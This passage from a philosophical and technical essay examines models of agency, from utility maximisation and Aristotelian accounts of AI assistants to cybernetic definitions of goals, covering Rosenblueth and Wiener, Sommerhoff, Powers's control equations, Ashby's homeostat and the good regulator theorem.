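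Their argument is about reasons in general, but it extends naturally to the claims that others make on an agent. Suppose the wood shelters a neighbour's house from the wind. If the neighbour has a claim on the wood's owner, that claim is a reason for the owner to care about the shelter, whether or not she already does. An instrumental reasoner only looks for ways to achieve goals it already has, so the neighbour's need can affect its choice only if its ranking already includes the neighbour's comfort, or if the neighbour can pay, sue or retaliate. It never recognises the claim itself as a reason to change the ranking.

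In a companion paper in *Human-Centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) compare two models that an AI assistant could use to understand people. On the economic model, a person is rational if their preferences are consistent and they take suitable means to their ends. The other model comes from Aristotle, who held that nobody can deliberate well in pursuit of a bad end. Sparks and Wright compare this with a geometer who wants to construct a square inside a circle. She has to use a proper geometrical construction, not just any method that produces the shape.

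One example is Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his relationships, which is entirely consistent with his preferences. An assistant built on the economic model would check that this is what he really wants and then help him get it. An Aristotelian assistant would take his true goal to be having the right amount of money and using it in the right way, compatibly with the rest of a good life.

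The case of Sherlock is harder for the economic model. He is addicted to a drug and keeps taking it although he thinks he should stop. An economist might say that he prefers to take the drug and has a second-order preference not to have that preference. But changing either preference would remove the conflict, so the assistant could just as well help him to stop minding his addiction. The Aristotelian assistant would side with his judgement that he should stop. This looks like the right result, and it doesn't require the assistant to overrule Sherlock's opinion of what is good for him.

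Defenders of the utility model can answer that the model doesn't specify where the ranking comes from. An agent might think carefully about which ends are good, accept the neighbour's claim and rank the outcomes accordingly. Its choices could still meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. So the argument works against instrumental reason as a complete account of rationality, but it doesn't rule out using a utility function to describe an agent that responds to claims.

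The omission is serious for someone building an AI system, though, because somebody has to supply the ranking. If it comes entirely from human preferences, the system inherits the faults in those preferences. Sparks and Wright note that slavery would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, thought it permissible. Russell himself agrees that nobody should want a perfectly "loyal" AI, since it might help its owner harm other people.

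Sparks and Wright also discuss problems with the Aristotelian alternative. It is paternalistic, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a good life. An assistant based on it would also be harder to build, because it would have to work out what is good for people as well as what they choose. Sparks and Wright reply that only humans can have human virtues, so a machine could never ignore what people do and believe. They admit that this doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. They also admit that a thinner standard might be enough, such as John Stuart Mill's principle of deferring to people's choices unless they harm others, and they accept that the economic model makes sense for predicting behaviour in markets.

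Their alternative is an account of the human good, so a forest counts only as far as it contributes to a good human life. Someone who thinks the forest matters in its own right needs a separate argument for that.

*Agency and Architectural Limits (2026)* makes the stronger claim that norms cannot govern a system built on optimisation, because of how it works inside. People can evaluate its behaviour against norms, and its output may imitate a real commitment, but on this view it remains a sophisticated instrument. The continuity condition gives the claim some support, because if a norm enters a utility function as a finite penalty, there are always some odds at which breaking it is worthwhile. But engineers can instead enforce a norm by removing forbidden actions before the system compares the rest. A defender of the claim would presumably say that the norm then governs the engineers and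 not the system. That may be true, but the system would still leave the neighbour's trees standing.

### A fixed agent in a changing world

In the usual model of an agent, the environment changes over time, but the agent's policy normally stays the same. This model works well for a program that plays Atari games or for a robot vacuum cleaner. Some AI researchers argue that it is misleading when the agent is a person, or a machine that people may need to change.

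Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. The standard method assumes that this function stays constant, so when applied to a child, it may project the child's present wishes into adulthood. Adults can make a similar mistake about themselves. Someone who puts off a tax return may assume that they will be just as willing to do it next month, although each delay makes delaying more of a habit. Someone who attributes another person's harmful behaviour to a rule that cannot change may see no point in negotiating.

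The worry about AI is that designers will take a model that began as a rough description of people and build machines that fit it accurately. If they expect an advanced system to run on an unchanging decision rule, they will imagine handing over control at a single moment. They will then think they have to solve every ethical and technical problem before that moment, and may overlook designs that people could keep correcting.

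Bateson supplies the step the argument still needs to reach its conclusion about resources. He pointed out that an organism facing a change such as a fall in temperature can adapt to its environment or adapt the environment to itself. He thought that most steps in evolution had been changes in the organism, while humans stood out for changing the environment. An agent with fixed goals can adjust its behaviour, but when the world doesn't match those goals, it can only make them match by changing the world.

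*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) criticises a widely used definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The definition assumes that the agent already has a boundary, goals and an environment to act in, and so ignores the process that produces them. Weinbaum and Veitas think intelligence starts with working out what the problems are. They also object that the agent in this picture can learn and adapt, while the environment can change only within limits set in advance. This leaves out cases in which two agents meet without knowing each other's goals and form new goals as they interact.

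The two complaints are compatible, because each concerns a different part of the model. In a Markov decision process, the state of the environment changes, but the transition function that governs those changes does not. A learning agent revises its policy during training, but its reward function stays the same, so in the basic model nothing that happens between agent and environment can alter the agent's goals. Designers often fix the policy too once training is over.

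A defender can reply that the model describes choices without recommending a particular design. A modeller can also count the agent's own memory and settings as part of the state, so that its actions can change them. Critics answer that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold. This is a real drawback, but a method can still be useful where its theorems don't apply.

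The fixed-policy assumption is also not specific to models that use utility. A robot that drives forward until it hits a wall and then stops has a fixed policy, and so does a thermostat. An objection to fixed policies therefore applies to simple regulators too.

Still, the claim that people build what they assume has some support from before the age of AI. In 1968, Bateson described companies, political parties, unions and nations as "self-maximizing entities", which the law treats more or less as persons. When Mr Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes. Bateson was glad that Mr Smith could never quite manage this, and that wiser parts of his mind still influenced some decisions. A machine that pursued only the company's objective would have no such parts unless its designers or training had put them there.

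### Is maximising what agents grow into?

Some critics think utility maximisation has also become an ideal of what an agent should be. Real people act on impulses, habits and half-formed plans. Theorists sometimes treat this as a shortfall, as if a "real" agent would maximise utility and any sufficiently advanced one eventually will. They often support this by arguing that other agents can exploit a chooser with inconsistent preferences. The critics suggest that agency is built from simpler capacities, such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and processing information, which could keep developing without ever producing a maximiser.

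They ask us to imagine two people. One regards the self as an illusion and spends years in meditation, trying to love everything for its own sake. The other thinks that only well-designed incentives stop people from murdering their neighbours for their rings. Neither is obviously more of an agent than the other, but anyone who wanted their cooperation would approach the two very differently. If an AI system's conception of agency affects its behaviour in a similar way, describing and training the system according to a particular model of agency could help make that model true of it.

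Other researchers have objected that this criticism is misdirected, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions belong to the theory of rationality and many accounts of agency don't use them. One such account is active inference, the theory behind Levine's "active predictor". The critics largely accept this, but say that people often assume without argument that agents will try to become rational in that sense.

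Another objection is that thinking in terms of goals remains a good way to anticipate how an AI system could become dangerous, even if strict utility maximisation is a poor model. The critics agree, but they caution that how people think about an AI system can affect what they build, and perhaps how the system behaves. In contrast, when the physicist Leo Szilard reportedly told Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, the advice made them more careful but did not change how the uranium behaved.

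The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that companies have strong incentives to build AI systems that pursue goals, because a system that could run a business by itself would be extremely valuable. Safety researchers therefore can't ignore such systems, whatever they think of the theory. The critics reply that status, altruism and cooperation also shape what companies do, but they admit that they have no worked-out alternative. The objection shows that goal-directed AI is likely, but not that it will maximise utility, because a system can deliver the results customers pay for without ranking every possible state of the world.

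## What is a goal in cybernetics?

Cybernetics offers a way to define a goal without assuming that agents are maximisers. The definition comes from a 1943 essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues. According to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called this essay "the first great paper on cybernetics". It defined a goal as an end state in which a system has reached "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

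"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. A description of the torpedo alone can't establish whether it has reached its goal, because that also depends on where the ship is. If the ship turns, the torpedo no longer achieves its goal by reaching the spot where it would have hit the ship. The goal is therefore a relation between the torpedo and the ship, not a state of the torpedo. A utility function can also assign value to a relation, but it does so by scoring whole outcomes. The 1943 paper instead defines a goal without scores, as a condition that the system either reaches or doesn't.

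### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues arrived at this definition by classifying behaviour, which they defined as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if it doesn't, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, and behaviour that uses feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse predicts the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

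"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that not all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but people can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. A homing torpedo is purposeful because signals from the target ship steer it.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this way of thinking to a group of American philosophers and psychologists that included Edwin Holt, whose courses Wiener took at Harvard. In 1915, Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. This creature only turns in circles. If it also has a second spot and fin on the opposite sides, each fin corrects the other's turn, and the creature swims toward the light. Holt compared a single reflex to a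 rocket that flies wherever it happens to point, and only the creature with both fins behaves with reference to something outside itself.

The correction is negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues used it to defend the use of the word "teleology", meaning explanation by purposes. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. But a torpedo's course depends on signals it is already receiving. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed to call behaviour teleological when the remaining error controls it, and to drop the idea of a cause that comes after its effect.

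Feedback doesn't guarantee that a machine will reach its goal. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect and overshoot by more each time, until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

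"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but its classification also includes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Nahas thinks the word "feedback" changes its meaning here. A signal from the frog sets off the strike, whereas signals from a target ship guide a torpedo all the way. A better definition would cover both cases without the ambiguity.

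### The dispute of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor examined each of the essay's definitions. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. This is a minor problem for the essay, because a still object, such as a lamp post in traffic, supplies no energy and so counts as passive.

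His point about "correlation" is more serious. The essay uses the word once without defining it, and it ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. But anything that stops moving ends up in some relation to something. Suppose a clockwork car runs across a kitchen and comes to rest against the fridge. It supplies its own energy and ends up in a definite spatial relation to another object, so if the definition is taken literally, the fridge could be its goal.

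Presumably the clockwork car doesn't count because nobody would interpret it as heading for the fridge. But this explanation relies heavily on the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues had admitted that their definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who picks up a glass chooses a purpose, and the muscle movements follow. They considered this a physiological fact, not just an interpretation.

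Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a torpedo sinks a ship, the wreckage also ends up on the seabed. If we call the ship the goal, and not the seabed, because the navy wanted to sink ships, we are describing the navy's purpose rather than the torpedo's.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in the essay. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes one of their examples, in which a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was steering. According to Nahas, the principle behind this was that an observer should be able to recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying or speculating about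 the structure of the thing that acts.

An observer can therefore distinguish the two by watching what happens when the supposed goal moves, without asking what anyone intended. When the man dodges, the car swerves after him, but when someone moves the fridge, the clockwork car runs straight past where the fridge had stood.

However, as Nahas notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened the definition so that passive objects could be purposeful, including a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. The needle passes the test because it follows a magnet that someone moves around it. This gives some support to Taylor's complaint that the definition covers too much.

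In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he should have offered his own account. He now explained purposeful behaviour by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and allowed that either could be tacit. For example, if a chair collapses under a man, he believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor credited the idea to the philosopher C. J. Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He also denied that the cyberneticians' thesis was new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed virtually the same view more than thirty years earlier in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, and his examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

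Taylor's account excludes the compass needle, but it also excludes the torpedo unless torpedoes have tacit beliefs. Accepting it would mean giving up on studying purpose in animals and machines by one method. The cyberneticians were right that an observer can find out what a system tracks without knowing anyone's wishes, but that doesn't show whose purpose the tracking serves. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas follows on this, accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose, as a torpedo serves the navy's, with having one, as a hungry cat does.

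Perry himself had similar doubts. According to Nahas, Perry thought a thermostat's response complements what the environment does, but that it is meaningless to say the response occurs in order to complement it. He looked for real purpose in learning. An animal that keeps trying different actions must have something in it that prompts the attempts and determines what would count as success.

### Searching for a pin

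Nahas recounts that in 1918 Perry described someone hunting for a pin. The hunt can go on even if there is no pin in the room. This is a problem for the 1943 definition, because it defines a goal as a relation to another object, which seems to require that the object exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler made this difficulty well known in the late 1950s as the problem of the missing goal object.

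The same thing happens when a cat waits at a mousehole after the mouse has gone. Its goal can't be a relation to the mouse in the hole, because no mouse is there. But the cat is doing exactly what it would do if the mouse were there, so it would be odd to conclude that it has no goal. The test of moving the goal doesn't help either, because there is no mouse to move.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* offers part of an answer, using a search for misplaced car keys as one example. Past experiences guide the search, rather than a future event. This explains how a search can happen without its object causing it, but not what the search is for, because a cat waiting to catch a mouse remembers earlier mice, not the one it is waiting for.

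Perry answered that the pin is a hypothetical complement to the search, as one might describe the lock that a key would fit if the lock existed. Nahas points out that the observer is then inferring the goal from the behaviour and attributing it to a "propensity" inside the searcher. Perry never made clear what a propensity was. The psychologist Edward Tolman ended up in much the same position. He claimed to identify purpose in behaviour itself, until his student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it. Tolman conceded this but insisted that the inference was objective.

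This would be a large concession for Rosenblueth and colleagues, since their method leaves out whatever is inside the object. Suppose a torpedo steers toward engine noise and someone fires it into an empty sea. The obvious description is that it will close in on any ship that comes within range. This describes either how the torpedo would behave in circumstances that may never arise or how its mechanism works. Two repairs to the 1943 definition each develop one of these possibilities.

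### Matching action to circumstance

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff published his account of goals in 1950. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (Simon, 1976) groups him with the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Richard Braithwaite, who also tried to replace talk of goals with terms that don't presuppose them. Sommerhoff's central idea, directive correlation, is that action and circumstances vary together in a way that keeps the outcome the same.

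Suppose a frog may be sitting to the left, in the centre or to the right of a snake, which can strike in any of the three directions. The snake catches the frog only in the three of the nine combinations where the strike matches the frog's position. Write c for the frog's position just before the strike, E(c) for where the frog will be when the strike lands, and R(c) for where the snake strikes. The strike is directively correlated with the frog's position if, for every c in some range, E(c) and R(c) together produce the outcome G, a caught frog, while E(c) combined with the strike for a different position does not. The definition also requires c to influence both E and R, so that the match is not accidental.

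A snake that always struck to the left would sometimes catch a frog, but its aim would not be correlated with the frog's position. The clockwork car fails to meet the definition for the same reason, since its course doesn't vary with the position of the fridge. The definition does cover the strike that had caused trouble in 1943, because it requires only that the frog's earlier position affect the snake's aim, whether or not any correction follows.

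Perry had similarly written of an organism that acts to produce a constant result in a variety of situations. Gwen Andrew calls a system's ability to reach a goal by any of several routes and under different circumstances "plasticity", and treats it as what distinguishes teleological explanation.

The definition of directive correlation may still cover too much. If someone pushes a ball up the side of a bowl, the displacement determines both where the ball is and which way gravity moves it, and the ball always returns to the bottom. Under *Directive correlation*, the journal index of Ross Ashby, the cybernetician who built a self-adjusting machine called the homeostat, lists notes from 1961 on how to get from simple equilibrium to Sommerhoff's relation. Nagel required the variables to be independent, so that any combination of them is physically possible. A snake can strike to the left when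 the frog is on the right, but a ball on the left side of a bowl can't roll further up that side by itself. Nagel's requirement therefore excludes the ball, and presumably the compass needle too.

Sommerhoff's definition also helps with the pin example, because it considers what would happen in other circumstances. If the pin had been under the chair or behind the curtain, the searcher would have found it there. Sommerhoff also required the outcome to occur in the actual case, so a search that cannot succeed doesn't qualify. But one could drop that requirement and say that a search is for a pin if it would succeed in enough of the places where a pin might have been.

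The observer still has to decide which possible circumstances matter, and several outcomes may fit the same behaviour. For example, whenever the snake catches a frog, there is also one frog fewer in the pond. The snake's strikes are directively correlated with respect to both outcomes, and nothing in the definition picks out the meal as the goal.

### Keeping a perception steady

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers argued that processes inside an organism produce its set point, and that nobody outside the organism can set it. He called the set point a reference signal, and said that another name for a natural reference signal is purpose. He thought that cyberneticians had instead described feedback from the point of view of an engineer, who sets a machine's dial from outside and cares about what the machine does to the world. Wiener's influential 1948 diagram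 labelled the dial setting "input", which psychologists took to mean a stimulus from the environment.

On this view, now known as perceptual control theory, a control system controls what it senses and varies its output in order to do so. The house from earlier can serve as an example, with a heating controller that adjusts the boiler smoothly instead of switching it on and off. Let p be the temperature that the sensor registers, d the temperature that the room would have without heating, and o the number of degrees that the heating adds. The reference is r, and the gain G is the number of degrees of heating that the controller adds for each degree of shortfall. Then

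p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and therefore

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose r is 20 and G is 50. If the unheated room would be at 5 degrees (d = 5), p = (1000 + 5)/51 = 19.71, and the heating adds 14.71 degrees. If d falls to −5, p = (1000 − 5)/51 = 19.51, and the heating adds 24.51 degrees. The 10-degree fall in d lowers the room's temperature by only 0.2 degrees. With a gain of 1, it would lower the temperature by 5 degrees, from 12.5 to 7.5. Turning the dial up by one degree with a gain of 50, however, raises p by 50/51 of a degree. The room never quite reaches 20 in cold weather, because this controller adds heat only when p is below r.

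The same figures illustrate Sommerhoff's idea, because the room stays close to 20 only when each value of d is paired with the matching amount of heating. If the heating added 14.71 degrees when d was −5, the room would be at 9.71, and if it added 24.51 degrees when d was 5, the room would be at 29.51.

Real loops also take time, which limits how abruptly they can respond. If d drops to −5 and the room cools to 9.71 before the controller reacts, a controller that immediately multiplied the gap by 50 would add about 515 degrees of heating. At the next step it would apply more than 24,000 degrees of cooling. Powers shows that a step-by-step model behaves sensibly if the output moves only part of the way toward its calculated value each time. Moving 1/(1 + G) of the way, here 1/51, brings the loop to its steady state in one step. Moving more than twice that far makes the loop swing more and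 more widely, like the patient's hand with the glass of water.

Powers tested the theory on people who used a control stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down unpredictably. He estimated a gain of at least about 30 in a typical case, enough to cancel roughly 97 per cent of the disturbance. A person in an experiment like this could just as well hold the bar a little above the mark. Powers argued that experimenters usually overlook this because they tell people where to hold the bar and then treat any distance from the mark as an error.

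When the gain is high, the output is very nearly r − d, whatever the exact value of G. Powers concluded that plotting the heating against the weather will give a neat line, but that the line reflects how the house responds to heat and cold and reveals little about the controller. Similarly, he argued that a bird's head follows an insect's movement so precisely because of the geometry of vision, and that the bird's nervous system could be far less regular. Powers therefore saw the match between action and circumstance, which Sommerhoff used to define a goal, as a by-product of keeping the input steady.

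Powers also applied the theory to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal keeps its supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes ten presses, it will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it will press 40 times. If each pellet takes ten presses but someone also adds one free pellet a minute, the animal will press only ten times a minute. With two free pellets a minute, it will stop. Powers found that this matched experimenters' earlier observations that animals press more when each pellet takes more presses, and less when food arrives anyway.

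These examples suggest how to identify a goal without asking the designer. An observer gently disturbs one variable after another and looks for the one where the system counteracts the disturbance. This test could show that the snake's goal is the meal rather than a smaller number of frogs in the pond, because a snake that can't sense the number of frogs can't control it.

The missing pin is no longer a problem either. The searcher's reference is the sight and feel of a pin between her fingers. What she perceives doesn't match it, and the mismatch keeps her searching whether or not there is a pin. The drawback is that a system can reach its goal, in this sense, without changing the world in the way an observer would expect. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the sensor stays warm while the rest of the room gets cold.

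Powers's theory also offers a way to draw Jonas's distinction, since the navy gives the torpedo its target, while a cat's reference signals come from inside the cat. But coming from inside may not be enough to make a purpose the cat's own. Nahas criticises the biologist Ernst Mayr for treating a purpose as an organism's own merely because its cause, a genetic program, is physically inside the organism. Nahas thinks a purpose needs an individual who benefits when it succeeds. That objection seems to apply to reference signals too.

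### What the relation does for the environment

Cyberneticians who call a goal a relation may mean very different things, and only some of these meanings bear on whether an agent treats its environment as a resource. Powers's version gives the least support to the idea that an agent doesn't treat its environment this way. His relation holds between a perception and a reference signal, both inside the agent, and the environment matters only as the path by which actions affect what the agent senses. He wrote that the arrow marked "output" in Wiener's diagram should be labelled "irrelevant side effects", because effects that never return to the system's input matter only to someone else. In the house example, the heating had to add two thirds more warmth on the colder day, but the equations don't include gas.

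This resembles the problem with a reward function that can't distinguish states with trees from states without them. A regulator can protect something it doesn't sense, directly or indirectly, only by accident. Sensing the right thing may not be enough. A parent who is trying to stop hearing a baby cry can use a bottle or earplugs, and only a parent who keeps track of how the baby is doing has a reason to prefer the bottle.

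Sommerhoff's relation, directive correlation, connects the agent's actions with the circumstances, so it requires the agent to respond to the environment as it is. This partly answers Bateson's complaint that purposeful people see only part of a loop. But directive correlation often makes exploitation efficient, as when a skilled logger adjusts every cut to the lean of the tree.

The 1943 definition comes closest to supporting the claim, because it includes the other thing in the goal. A resource is a means to something else, but the ship isn't a means to the torpedo's goal of hitting the ship. Nor is the frog a means to catching the frog, although it may be a means to a meal. In this narrow sense, the agent isn't treating the other thing as a resource. But the agent can still harm it, as in the cyberneticians' own examples of the ship, the frog and the man on the road.

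Some relations can be maintained only if the thing the agent is related to survives. A sheepdog whose goal is to keep the flock together needs a flock, and an agent whose goal was to live beside a healthy forest would need the forest to stay healthy. But this protection depends on the particular relation the agent maintains, not on the goal being a relation, and it covers only what that relation includes. For example, the sheepdog can keep the flock together while the flock eats the hillside bare.

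## How do agent and environment shape each other in the cybernetic account?

A thermostat wired to an air conditioner, as in Levine's test, cannot correct the mistake. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ross Ashby asked how an animal corrects itself in such cases. He began with a kitten whose first reactions to a fire are chaotic and whose later ones are effective. He called an animal "adapted" when it and its environment act on each other in a way that makes the whole stable. On this definition, a reaction is adapted only relative to particular surroundings.

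### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test his answer. It has four similar units, each with a pivoted magnet on top and a wire that dips into a trough of water. The further a magnet swings from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three. The currents a unit receives turn its magnet, so every movement alters the currents that caused it.

Each connection has two settings, which determine the direction in which the incoming current pushes the magnet and how much of the current gets through. Some combinations of settings make the magnets settle in the centre and return there after a push, while others make the magnets move further and further to the side after even a small push.

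The magnets' positions represent what Ashby called essential variables, such as an animal's body temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a rotary switch starts stepping through 25 positions. Each position gives the unit new settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch has no information about which position would be better, so it keeps stepping until its magnet is back within bounds. The machine therefore leaves any combination that leads to a runaway and keeps the first that doesn't. Ashby called this property ultrastability.

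In one test, Ashby connected two units and then reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand. The magnets became unstable, and unit 1's switch moved to a new position. This position happened to work because it reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, cancelling his change. When he reversed the connection again, the switch had to move three times before it reached a position that worked.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected the wrong way round to an aeroplane's ailerons. The automatic pilot would make every roll steeper until the plane crashed. A homeostat in its place would also begin by making the roll steeper, but the growing deviation would set off its switches, and it would keep the first setting that levelled the plane. It would recover without a record of which device does what, although Levine's thermostat test suggested that an agent needs one. However,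 it would first go through a series of failed trials, any of which might be fatal. Ashby therefore required an organism to start changing its behaviour well before its essential variables reach the limits of survival.

He thought real organisms work this way. His example was Stentor, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When the biologist Jennings released a cloud of carmine particles over one, it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water around its mouth, then contracted into its tube. If the particles kept coming, it eventually broke loose and swam off to build a tube elsewhere, exchanging one environment for another.

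When Ashby discussed the two-unit test, he called unit 1 the "organism" and compared his own intervention to an experimenter moving a rat to a maze where the food is on the other side. But one could equally call unit 3 the organism and the other three its environment. The British Library (2016) describes all four units as reacting to "their respective environments" when someone pushes one out of position. If all four switches are working, each unit adapts to an environment that is also adapting to it. Unit 1 can't settle on an arrangement that drives unit 2 out of bounds, because unit 2 will then change its own settings and disturb unit 1 again.

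This comes closer to an agent that has to accommodate its surroundings than anything in the last chapter of the story. But it depends on the surroundings having limits of their own and a way to enforce them. If someone disconnected unit 2's switch, its magnet could stay jammed at one side for as long as the other three remained within bounds. A forest can affect the people who clear it, for instance through floods, but it has nothing like the switch, which would keep stepping until the felling stopped.

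Another of Ashby's tests shows how much an agent's internal settings can come to depend on its environment. He joined two of the machine's magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, then searched until it found settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings had relied on it.

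### Enough responses

Searching at random helps only if one of the available settings works. Ashby (1956) stated a minimum requirement, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The Cybernetics Society quotes his summary of the law, "only variety can destroy variety", where "variety" means the number of different possibilities.

Suppose a storeroom has a heater with two settings and a cooler. With everything off, the room is the same temperature as outside. High heat adds 20 degrees, low heat adds 10, and the cooler removes 10. The table gives the room's temperature for each combination of weather and response.

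| Outside | High heat | Low heat | Everything off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10°C | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 20°C | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30°C | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

With all four responses, the storekeeper can keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather. If the heater breaks, she has only two responses left, and the room will have at least two different temperatures, for example 0 degrees on the two colder kinds of day and 20 on the two warmer ones. If the cooler breaks as well, the room will have four different temperatures.

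The reason is that no temperature appears twice in the same column. If the storekeeper will accept only k different temperatures, each response can deal with at most k kinds of weather. With D kinds of weather and R responses, D can therefore be no greater than k × R, so

k ≥ D / R

or, in logarithms, log k ≥ log D − log R. The variety left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

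Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success, because they also have to be the right ones and the storekeeper has to choose correctly among them. She may also need fewer than the formula gives if some column contains repeats. With thick enough walls, for example, a day at 0 degrees and a day at 10 might have the same effect indoors, so the building would do part of the regulating and one response would work for both days.

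### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a bolder claim about how a regulator must match its responses to circumstances. They started from Sommerhoff's scheme, in which action and circumstances vary together so that the outcome stays good. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant while the bird's angle, the wind and the light vary. The hunter is a good regulator if he adjusts his aim to them so that the shot hits.

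Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly. When a cow's blood gets colder, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this happens only after an error, the drop in blood temperature. If someone blows icy air past the cow, its blood warms up without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. Conant and Ashby considered error correction inferior because it always leaves some variation, as in Powers's equations, where the room's temperature never quite reached the set point.

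For the proof, they measured success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy H(Z) is zero if the outcome is always the same, as when the storekeeper always keeps the room at 20 degrees. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin on 10-degree days to choose between low heat and leaving everything off. If the four kinds of weather are equally common, the room will be at 10 degrees one day in eight, and the entropy (with logarithms to base 2) rises to about 0.54.

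The proof generalises from cases like the coin toss. If a regulator keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible, all the actions it takes in the same circumstances must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one action to the other could make the outcomes more unequal in frequency, which would lower the entropy further. The regulator could therefore drop all but one of the actions without doing any worse. The simplest optimal regulator is a function that assigns one action to each state of the system. In the storeroom, for example, it assigns high heat to 0 degrees and low heat to 10. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

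The theorem proves less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may succeed equally well without being models, although they describe these as unnecessarily complex. They still conclude that designers have to build models, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator.

That conclusion depends on a very weak sense of "model". Nobody could use the storekeeper's list of settings to predict tomorrow's weather or to work out how fast the room would cool if the heater failed. The function can even be constant. If a room stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather, with everything switched off, then a regulator that never does anything is optimal, and by this definition it is a model of the room. The criterion of success is weak too, since a room that always stays at freezing point also has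 zero entropy.

The theorem's proof is about a regulator that could take different actions in different circumstances, but some readers have stretched the theorem well beyond this. The Cybernetics Society infers from it that a table must contain a model of itself to persist, and locates the model in the table's internal stresses and strains. The proof doesn't cover this case, because a table has no actions to choose from.

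### Beliefs in a thermostat

Artificial life researchers have built many simple creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model of their surroundings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to explain these cases while keeping part of Conant and Ashby's idea. They replace the claim that a regulator is a model with the claim that an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs.

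A simple thermostat shows how this works. Suppose that at each time step the room gains a degree if the boiler is on and loses one if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches the boiler on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. An observer counts any temperature from 19 to 21 as success.

If the room is at 19 degrees with the boiler on, it warms to 20 in the next step with the boiler still on. The room then reaches 21 and the boiler goes off, cools to 20 with the boiler still off, and returns to 19, when the boiler comes on again. These four combinations of room and thermostat form a closed set, meaning that the system never leaves them once it is in one, and all four count as success. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if at least one such set exists.

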